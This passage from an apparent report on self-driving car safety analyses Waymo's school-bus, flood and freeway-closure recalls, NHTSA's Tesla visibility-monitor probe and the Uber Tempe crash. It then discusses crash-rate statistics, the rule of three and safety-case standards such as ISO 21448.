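Waymo's engineers found the behaviour in October while analysing an increase in the number of cars passing school buses. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to send out a hotfix, a correction outside the normal release schedule, which reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, cars no longer prioritise moving out of another vehicle's way over waiting for a school bus. Waymo then recalled 3,067 cars, all of which already had the fix. It linked the behaviour to 12 traffic citations from between 25 September and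 14 November, and reported no collisions.

The cars had recognised the buses, since they slowed or stopped for them first. The documented fault was a wrong prediction combined with a wrong order of priorities. It was at least partly a design problem, because Waymo could correct it by changing which goal comes first. It could also involve overfitting, if the new prediction method had learned something about buses that did not hold at school stops, but the report does not describe how Waymo trained or tested the method.

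### How an update can break behaviour that worked

Engineers call it a regression when new software does worse at something the old software did well. Regressions are hard to foresee in a driving system because its parts depend on each other's outputs.

Suppose that the old predictor never gave a stopped school bus more than a 5 per cent chance of being about to pull away, and that the car moves aside when this chance exceeds 30 per cent. The car would then always wait. Now suppose that a new predictor is better at noticing when buses are about to leave, but gives one stopped school bus in 200 a chance of 35 per cent. The car would drive past that bus, although nobody had changed the rule for moving aside and nothing on the road was new. (These figures are invented, and so are those in the next example.)

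If a hand-written rule controls when the car moves aside, its threshold suited the old predictor and needed adjusting. If a trained network controls this, the update caused a distribution shift inside the car, even if the streets of Atlanta and Austin had not changed, because the network now received predictions unlike those it had trained on.

A developer who looks only at the overall score could miss such a regression and release the new version. In a hypothetical test of 100,000 predictions, 50 concern stopped school buses. The old predictor makes 5,000 errors, none of them about school buses, and the new one makes 4,500, including 10 about school buses. The overall error rate falls from 5 to 4.5 per cent, while the error rate for school buses rises from 0 to 20 per cent.

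About seven weeks passed between the broad deployment of the August release and the start of the hotfix. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove about 14 million miles in that time, although some cars may have received the release later than others. The case shows why a developer has to repeat old tests after each update, including tests of behaviour the update was not meant to change.

In December 2025, Waymo described a validation layer that checks planned paths against traffic law, but the software its cars were running that autumn may not have included it. If the layer was already in use, it did not stop the cars from passing the buses, possibly because it relied on the same predictions as the planner.

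### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo had finished installing the fix, another of its cars passed a school bus in Austin. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car was driving east in clear daylight on an undivided street with two through lanes in each direction. On the other side of the street, a school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended.

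The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to remote assistance, a service in which a human advises a driverless car from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus, and one more followed the Waymo. There was no crash.

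On the evidence so far, this was a human error, because the agent gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the agent gave that answer. The software also contributed. A competent driver would hardly need to ask whether a bus with strobing lights and extended stop arms was showing active signals, so the question suggests that the car's recognition of the signals was uncertain. But the car responded soundly to that uncertainty by stopping before it asked.

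Remote assistance is a fallback here, and it has its own error rate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Waymo's cars asked remote agents about school buses 1,000 times a week, and the agents wrongly told them to proceed once in 500 answers. Remote assistance alone would then cause two violations a week. A car's correct stop doesn't protect anyone if a single wrong answer can override it. A developer could require a second check before a car passes anything that looks like a school bus, since the wait is usually less than a minute.

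Before the January incident, NHTSA had already asked Waymo about this arrangement in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December. The agency asked what role remote assistance plays at school buses and what criteria the car or the agent uses to decide whether the car may proceed.

### Violations after the fix

Austin's school district had doubted the fix from the start. In a letter of 20 November 2025, it wrote that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended" and demanded that the company stop driving during school travel hours (Austin ISD, 2025). The head of NHTSA's defects office cited 19 documented incidents and asked Waymo whether it would comply with the district's demand and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

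Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that, according to the district, five of the incidents happened in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo believed that its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. The fix took until 17 November to reach every car, so some of the five incidents may have involved cars without it, but a missing update cannot explain the incident on 12 January. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

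On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the opening document as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date". *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, whose writers read the document, adds that NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found the remedy inadequate.

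The fix may have reduced the violations even if most of them came after it. There were about 9 school weeks between mid-September and 17 November 2025, and about 36 between then and the start of the query. With four times as many school weeks after the fix, most violations could have come after it even if the weekly rate had dropped by two-thirds. But if the violations ended in March, as Waymo's statement about citations might suggest, those after the fix took place within about 16 school weeks, and their weekly rate was more than half the earlier rate. Both estimates assume that the cars met the same number of school buses each week.

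The fix addressed one cause of the behaviour, but a car can pass a school bus for other reasons, including a wrong answer from an agent. Besides finding and correcting a cause, a developer therefore has to show an assessor that the dangerous behaviour has become rare.

### Flooded roads: the car detected the hazard

Waymo's two recalls of spring 2026 involve different faults. A car may fail to recognise a hazard, or it may recognise the hazard but give too much weight to something else.

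On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and kept going. The recall covered 3,791 cars with the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's driving system. The report describes a defect that can occur on higher-speed roads, where the car "may slow but not stop".

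Perception had therefore worked at least in part. The report does not include the car's distance from the water when it detected it, and late detection could have contributed. At 40 mph, a car that brakes gently at 3 m/s² needs about 53 metres to stop. But the car carried on at reduced speed after detecting the water, which points mainly to how the system assessed the hazard. The developer may have designed it to be cautious about stopping on fast roads, because the car behind might not stop in time. That design choice would have given the wrong result in deep water. The planner could also have learned from its training data that slowing down is enough, since most water on roads is shallow. This would be overfitting in the broad sense, but the report contains no evidence for either explanation.

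Waymo's first remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Narrowing the operational design domain in this way makes the failure less frequent, but it does not change how the cars respond to water, so the software remains as brittle as before. This restriction also depends on predicting where water will be, so it would not help if a water main burst on a dry day. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

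### Closed freeways: recognition, priorities or both

The second recall concerned construction zones on freeways and covered 3,871 cars. In Phoenix, one Waymo on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognise and respond to closures.

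On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between closure cones into freeway lanes with active construction. According to the report, the system may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* opens with the failure to recognise closures, which is the documented cause in Phoenix but only one of the two possible causes in the Bay Area.

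To tell whether recognition or planning was at fault, a developer could replay the scene in simulation and mark the lane as closed by hand in the car's description of its surroundings. If the car then stays out of the lane, recognition was at fault, but if it still drives between the cones, planning was. Both may be at fault, in which case fixing only recognition would leave the car entering some closed lanes.

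The Phoenix events are the most likely examples of brittleness in these recalls, because a competent driver can read a sign at a closed ramp. They do not show why the network missed the signs. It may have been trained on too few examples of closed ramps, or it may have learned to rely on another cue that was absent in Phoenix, as TransFuser++ relied on a warning sign in Gerstenecker and colleagues' simulated construction sites.

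Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. Cars running the same software can all make the same mistake at the same closure, so the 13 events may amount to about three independent failures. This makes them weak evidence of how often the fault occurs in general, but they do show how quickly one fault can affect many cars in a fleet.

A remedy for one kind of closure may not cover another. Waymo had taken measures against freeway closures after Phoenix, but in May its cars entered lanes that were closed with cones. A broader software update, which Waymo installed between 16 and 29 June, improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. Because the update changed both recognition and priorities, better results after June would not show which had caused the May events.

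### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Drivers who use Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving (FSD) software have to take over when its cameras can no longer see well enough. Tesla began phasing out radar in its cars in mid-2021 and introduced a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

NHTSA began investigating this monitor in October 2024, after four crash reports. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or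 had never detected it.

The driving software missed the vehicle, and the monitor did not warn in time that the cameras were impaired. Both depended on the same cameras, so the same glare could affect both.

A late alert may be no better than no alert. A driver at 100 km/h who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 134 metres to stop, so to avoid a stationary vehicle, the alert has to come at least 4.8 seconds before the car would otherwise hit it. A driver who has been relying on the system may need longer.

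Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The company has also announced a technique called direct photon counting, which it says eliminates the problem with glare. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced the technique or which cars had it.

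The preliminary evaluation had covered about 2.4 million cars, and NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The agency followed up on 2 July with a long list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), and gave Tesla until 12 August to answer. Several of them bear directly on whether the monitor was overfitted:

- How large were the training, validation and test sets for two versions of the monitor, and how many examples in each set showed fog, glare or airborne dust?
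- How often did the monitor give correct alarms and false alarms, how often did it miss poor visibility, and at what threshold did it raise an alarm?
- What does Tesla mean by "regressions", a term it often uses in internal documents that bear on this system?
- What has Tesla changed since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and did those changes lead to more missed detections?

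NHTSA could use the answers to check for particular faults. If the training set had thousands of pictures of fog but only a few of dust, poor performance in dust would be unsurprising. If the monitor did much better on training pictures of glare than on test pictures of glare, it would be overfitted in the narrow sense. If Tesla had raised the alarm threshold to avoid false alarms, the monitor could have warned too late even if its network recognised glare well enough.

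The public evidence supports a design explanation more strongly than overfitting. Tesla chose to rely on cameras alone, and these crashes happened in conditions where cameras work poorly. NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The agency also wants to know why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its sound in 2024. A driver could overlook a silent yellow alert even if the monitor worked perfectly.

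NHTSA cannot tell from nine crashes how often the monitor fails. When a warning comes in time and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to investigate. An investigation that starts from crashes will therefore find mostly missing, late or ignored warnings, whether the monitor works 50 per cent of the time or 99.9 per cent.

### The 2018 death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data and published its full findings in 2019.

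The car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed the system to expect pedestrians outside crossings. They had also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety management among the contributing factors.

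The software's changing labels for the pedestrian look like brittleness in recognition, but the loss of her earlier positions and the braking delay came from engineering decisions. Investigators could separate these causes because they had a record of the software's output at each moment. If they had known only that the car hit a pedestrian at night, they might have blamed the darkness or the network alone.

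### What evidence would settle the causes

The newer cases lack such a public record. Each would need different evidence to show whether overfitting played a part:

| Case | Explanation that fits best so far | Evidence that could show overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo at school buses, autumn 2025 | a regression and wrong priorities | prediction errors at school stops, in the training data and on the road |
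| Waymo in Austin, January 2026 | human error after a correct stop | how often cars are unsure about the signals of buses in new places |
| Waymo on a flooded road | wrong priorities | responses to deep and shallow water, compared with the training examples |
| Waymo at closed ramps in Phoenix | brittle recognition | recognition of closure signs that differ from those in training |
| Waymo among cones in the Bay Area | recognition, priorities or both | replays with the closed lane entered by hand, then tests on new cone layouts |
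| Tesla in glare, fog and dust | camera limits and a monitor that missed them | the monitor's errors on training pictures and on new ones |

### What the case files leave out

Official cases are a selective sample of failures. The bus in the January incident carried cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, and a district without such cameras would have had less evidence to send to Waymo or NHTSA. The first NHTSA investigation involving school buses began with a media report. If a car passes too close to a cyclist, or brakes late for a pedestrian who then steps back, the event may be recorded only in the company's logs, which can also have gaps. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes in the same way, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

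Outsiders also cannot examine the networks, and companies' answers to investigators may be confidential. In January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. It is examining whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. In the public copy of Waymo's answers, some questions are followed only by blank space. NHTSA may have the full answers, but independent researchers cannot use them to check whether a network had learned the wrong cue.

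Finally, the files rarely include how often the cars handled the same situation correctly. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars had met a stopped school bus. The public has only a rough indication, from a January 2026 statement quoted in Education Week (2026) that Waymo's cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". School officials in Austin and Atlanta documented a total of 25 violations in the first part of the investigation. If these fell within 13 weeks, and "thousands" meant 2,000 encounters a week, the rate would be about one violation in 1,000 encounters. At 9,000 a week, it would be about one in 4,700. Both calculations understate the rate in those two cities, because they divide by encounters from the whole country.

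A comparison with human drivers has the same problem. According to School Bus Fleet, Austin's school district has reported thousands of stop-arm violations in the 2025–26 school year, and officials attribute the vast majority to human drivers. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos, so the totals do not show which is more likely to pass a given stopped bus. That would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered, just as calculating a crash rate requires knowing the number of miles driven.

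## What crash statistics say about brittleness

A crash rate is a fleet's crashes divided by the miles it drove, so it averages failures over all the driving, including the driving that went well. Waymo's crash rate is far below that of human drivers in the same cities, which is strong evidence that its cars are safer there on average. But a car with a low crash rate can still be brittle in situations it rarely encounters.

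### Waymo's record over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
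|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, pedestrian hit | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, one vehicle hit another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99.7% |

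The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages. The exact Poisson method gives the intervals, each of which is the range of average rates that could plausibly have produced the count. The intervals don't include any uncertainty in the human figures.

Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark in four steps:

1. They took police crash records and estimates of miles driven from the counties where Waymo operates, and kept only passenger vehicles on surface streets, which excludes freeways.
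2. They counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human fleet, while a Waymo's collision usually involves only one from Waymo's.
3. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.
4. They raised the number of injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of them never reach the police.

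The last correction raises the benchmark from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 82 per cent below the corrected benchmark, and would still be 74 per cent below it without the correction. The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

The methods have passed peer review. The latest peer-reviewed study, by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the study found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The figures to June 2026 come from the company's update.

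### Checks by insurers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, per mile than human drivers. The first figure compares 64 crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles with 900,509 in about 222 billion miles of human driving, according to Collision Repair Mag. The Poisson calculation gives a range of about 60 to 76 per cent for that reduction. IIHS chose its own method but had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

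The results varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin. The Austin figure means little because it comes from only about 555,000 miles, in which human drivers would have had roughly two crashes. The San Francisco result is harder to explain, because IIHS found only 35 per cent fewer crashes there, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the IIHS figure may reflect inconsistency about which crashes count as reportable.

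Waymo's high percentage reduction in San Francisco is also due in large part to the human benchmark there. Its cars have similar rates of injury crashes in San Francisco and Los Angeles, 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human benchmarks are 6.71 and 2.49, so the reductions are 90 and 65 per cent. A percentage reduction is therefore a poor measure of how well the same software performs in different cities, and an assessor should look at the car's own crash rate as well.

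Some critics say that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average car on the road mainly shows the benefit of automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The reinsurer Swiss Re's study of insurance claims, done in collaboration with Waymo, weakens this objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population, and still had 90 per cent fewer than recent cars with modern driver assistance, as *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports.

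### Why Tesla's figures are hard to compare

IIHS compared only Waymo with human drivers because no other company had published enough mileage. Tesla's supervised driving raises a further problem, since its crash figures measure the software and the driver together. Suppose that the software would crash once every 10,000 miles on its own, and that drivers prevent 99 of every 100 crashes. The fleet then has one crash per million miles. IIHS's human drivers had about four, so the supervised cars would look four times as safe as human drivers even though the software alone would crash 25 times as often. (The figures for the software are invented.)

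Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. If they drive themselves in heavy rain, the hardest miles count toward the record of human driving instead of the system's.

Raw crash counts do not help either. Most of the crash reports that US companies file for level 2 systems concern Teslas, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. To compare Tesla's unsupervised Robotaxis with Waymo's cars, a researcher would need the Robotaxis' driverless miles and crashes, separate from the supervised ones, and a human benchmark for the same streets. IIHS separated Waymo's driverless crashes from its supervised ones, excluding 25 of the company's 89 reportable crashes because a person was supervising the car.

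### What a low crash rate rules out

A crash rate measures the whole system in real traffic, including the networks, the checks on their output and the remote staff. If a network misses a cyclist in one camera image but lidar or the next image corrects the error, the miss does not affect the crash rate. The tests in simulators and on recordings mostly measured networks without these safeguards. For a regulator deciding whether to allow a service, the harm that gets past the safeguards matters more than the number of wrong outputs.

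Real roads also produce situations that no tester listed. Waymo argues that at its scale, difficult situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car happen regularly. It says its crash rate would be higher if its cars could not handle many of them.

The single-vehicle crashes support this argument. When the models in Gao and colleagues' simulations failed to make a turn, they mostly left the road or hit something beside it. On real streets, a fault like that would cause single-vehicle crashes. Waymo's cars had 2 single-vehicle crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had 72.

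The record also limits how much harm brittleness can have done so far. Suppose that all 183 injury crashes happened in situations that were new to the networks:

- If the cars met such a situation once every 10,000 miles, they met about 27,000 of them, and about one in 150 ended in an injury crash.
- If they met one every 10 million miles, they met only about 27. The record would then be compatible with an injury crash every time.

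Crash statistics can therefore rule out severe brittleness in common situations, but not in very rare ones.

### What an average can hide

Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations material. According to Infobae, he thinks they play down edge cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents.

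The arithmetic supports him on rare failures. If Waymo's cars had a fault that caused one more injury crash every 10 million miles, there would have been 27 more crashes, and the overall reduction would be 79.5 per cent instead of 82.1. The figure would be the same even if all 27 victims were wheelchair users. Waymo publishes a list of its crashes, so someone who read the individual reports could notice the pattern.

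Researchers can also look for unusual failures in the mix of crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does this for every company that reports to NHTSA, including those that do not publish their mileage. But a change in the mix doesn't show whether a type of crash has become more frequent. Rear-end collisions make up 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17 per cent of those expected with human drivers, yet Waymo's rate of them is about half the human rate.

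Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, argues in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023) that developers cannot model every possibility, so the ways in which a network fails are extremely hard to predict. One of her examples is a Cruise robotaxi with lidar, radar and cameras that ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. According to Cruise, a model had estimated where the back of the bus would be from the dimensions of a normal bus, and had rejected lidar data that correctly detected the bus.

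Cummings expects the same kind of error when a fleet moves to a city with different buses, a problem she calls model drift. Such errors would be slow to show up in Waymo's average, because Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles account for 89 per cent of the miles and Atlanta for only 3 per cent. Infobae reports that Waymo operates in more than ten cities, twice as many as the comparison covers. The miles also include little or no driving in snow.

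Cummings also writes that self-driving cars appeared to have about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions. The IIHS study contradicts this for Waymo, finding that its cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles ran into them 40 per cent less often. Cummings's arguments about unpredictable failures and model drift do not depend on her rear-end collision figure.

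### Dangerous acts without a crash

Cummings describes Cruise cars that drove through active firefighting scenes and over downed power lines. In another case, about 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the company's operations centre and caused a large traffic jam. A stopped car could cause a death by delaying an ambulance, and a crash rate would not include that death.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if the Waymo may have contributed. This makes the comparison fair, because police records leave out human-driven vehicles that nothing touched. However, if a car swerves for no reason and two others collide while avoiding it, the crash isn't counted against the car that swerved, whether a person or Waymo's software was driving it.

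The school bus violations did not add to Waymo's crash count because the company reported no collisions in those incidents. The comparison covers only surface streets, so it excludes the May 2026 events in closed freeway lanes.

### The rule of three

Deaths are too rare for a comparison so far. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and counts them with serious-injury crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, which Liu and colleagues cite, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. For a fleet with no deaths, a simple rule gives the answer.

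If the chance of an event is *r* in each mile, the chance of no event in *n* miles is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*rn*)

If a fleet has *r* events per mile on average, the probability that it has none in *n* miles falls to 5 per cent when *rn* = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, or about 3. At any rate above 3/*n*, the fleet would have a more than 95 per cent chance of at least one event. So if a fleet has had no events in *n* miles, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

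A perfect record may prove little if it covers too few miles. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for both Atlanta and Los Angeles, but only the Los Angeles record is good evidence of an improvement. Waymo's cars drove 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash, so the rule gives an upper bound of 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. For the 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, the upper bound is 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15.

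For deaths, take a benchmark of 1.09 per 100 million miles, close to the US rate of 1.13 in 2018. The fleet needs

*n* = 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show that its rate is lower. With the US rate for 2022, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts at 1.34, it would need about 224 million. Both are national rates that include freeways and country roads, so a fair test for Waymo would need a benchmark for its own streets.

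Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost reach the first figure, but its three serious crashes may include deaths. Each fatal crash raises the distance required:

| Fatal crashes so far | Upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 / *n* | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 / *n* | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 / *n* | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 / *n* | 711 million |

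A car whose true rate of fatal crashes is half the benchmark can easily fail the test at 275 million miles. It would average 1.5 fatal crashes over that distance and have only a 22 per cent chance of having none.

### Which miles count after an update

The rule of three assumes that the rate *r* stays the same for all *n* miles. A new software release may have a different rate from the version that drove the earlier miles.

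Waymo's total mileage grew by about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or 3.9 million a week. At that pace, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months. A release that stays on the road for six weeks covers about 23 million miles, which is too few to show that it meets the benchmark. Even with no deaths, the upper bound for that release alone would be 13 deaths per 100 million miles, twelve times the benchmark.

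Waymo therefore pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that dividing them would weaken the statistics, that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that researchers also pool different manufacturers' systems when they study automatic emergency braking. Pooling gives a good estimate of what the fleet has done so far, but it can hide a bad release. Suppose an update had doubled the rate of injury crashes for 14 million miles, about as far as Waymo's cars drove with the school bus fault. That would have caused about nine more injury crashes and lowered the overall reduction from 82.1 to 81.2 per cent.

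Comparing successive editions of the figures is a more sensitive test. Waymo's edition for December 2025 covers 170.7 million miles, so subtraction gives the crashes in the 100.6 million miles added since then. The rate of injury crashes fell from 0.71 to 0.61 per million miles, and the rate of crashes with an airbag deployment rose from 0.28 to 0.32. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, so there is no sign that the newer software or the added Atlanta miles made the average worse.

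An assessor could also give the old miles partial credit:

miles that count = new miles + *w* × old miles

where *w* lies between 0 and 1. With 20 million new miles, 250 million old ones and no deaths, the upper bound is 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles if *w* = 1, 2.1 if *w* = 0.5 and 15 if *w* = 0. The conclusion thus depends mostly on *w*, and the death count cannot supply it. The developer has to justify *w* with evidence that the new release behaves like the old one, including in rare situations.

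### A test that both sides could accept

Waymo says that it uses its safety case to decide, before each release, whether its cars are safe enough, and that the crash record serves as a check afterwards. It does not claim that the crash record proves the cars are safe enough. Cummings argues that companies should not be left to police themselves. Both positions are compatible with a forecast made in advance and checked by an outsider.

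Before launching a new release or entering a new city, the company would publish the crash rate it expects and how often per encounter it expects its cars to commit certain dangerous acts, such as passing a stopped school bus or blocking a fire engine. An outside body would then count both, separately for each city and release. The separate counts would address Koopman's complaint about aggregates, and a series of correct forecasts would give the company grounds for counting its earlier miles as evidence.

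Such a test could produce a result much sooner than a count of deaths. By the rule of three, showing that a car illegally passes fewer than one in 10,000 stopped school buses takes 30,000 encounters without a violation. If "thousands" of encounters a week means 2,000 to 9,000, Waymo's fleet would need 3 to 15 weeks. A single software release might stay on the road that long. However, the result would apply only to school buses, and someone would have to choose which other acts to count.

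## What a safety case must argue about a learned driving function

A crash rate describes driving that a fleet has already done. A developer who wants to release new software or enter a new city has to use that record, along with tests, to make an argument about future driving. A safety case sets out this argument so that others can check it.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts from a claim, for example that a car can drive in a particular city without unreasonable risk. The developer divides the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and assumptions are statements the argument relies on but does not prove. A defeater is a statement that would invalidate the argument if it were true.

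Brittleness can supply a defeater for each part of the case:

| Part | Example | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The car detects pedestrians at night in the new city | On a supervised drive there, it missed one |
| Evidence | It found 998 of 1,000 pedestrians in a test | The training set contained near-copies of the test pictures |
| Argument | The test resembles nights in the new city | Nearly all the test pedestrians were on painted crossings |
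| Assumption | The network copes with light levels between those tested | It fails under one type of street lamp |

A missed pedestrian is direct evidence against the claim that the driving function detects pedestrians. If nearly all the pedestrians in the test were on crossings, the claim may still be true, but the test is poor evidence for it.

A test result therefore supports a claim about the road only if the tests represent the road and the network behaves smoothly between the test points. Suppose a car stops 4 metres short of a pedestrian when visibility is 200 metres, and 3 metres short when it is 100 metres. If a change of one metre in visibility can never change this margin by more than *L* metres, then anywhere between the two tests

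margin ≥ (4 + 3 − 100 × *L*) ÷ 2

With *L* = 0.02, the car always stops at least 2.5 metres short. With *L* = 0.1, the formula gives −1.5 metres, so the car could hit the pedestrian at some visibility between two tests that it passed. (The figures are invented.)

An engineer can work out such a limit for a brake from its physics. Usually nobody can prove a useful limit for a large driving network, so the developer has to estimate it from more tests. The limit may not be small. In Priyadershi and Frtunikj's tests, even mild noise noticeably shifted some of Alpamayo R1's plans, though chance may explain part of the shift. Other changes, such as whether a construction site has a warning sign, have no intermediate steps to test.

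### The four areas of ISO 21448

The older automotive safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a failed sensor or a software error. A brittle network can cause a crash without any malfunction, and ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: light rain, which the car handles well | Area 2: low sun, in which it often misses brake lights |
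| Unknown | Area 4: an odd vehicle that it would handle well | Area 3: a person carrying plywood, whom it would miss |

The developer has to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios (area 2) and unknown ones (area 3) to an acceptable level. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes this process as a loop. Verification tests the known scenarios, and validation looks for unknown ones. When validation finds one, it becomes a known scenario, and the developer changes the system and tests again. The loop ends when the estimated remaining risk is small enough. ISO 21448 does not set a figure for this, so the developer has to choose a criterion and justify it. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

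A retrained network may fail in a scenario that the old version handled well. That scenario then moves from area 1 to area 3 until someone repeats the test. This happened with stopped school buses after Waymo's August 2025 software update.

### Other standards and methods

Four other documents deal with learned driving functions or with the systems that contain them:

| Document | Status | What it asks for | Required failure rate |
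|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | specification published in 2024 | safety requirements for AI components, control of their data, checks during use and an assurance argument | none |
| UL 4600 | third edition, 2023 | a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle, independent assessment and indicators that show in use whether its claims still hold | none |
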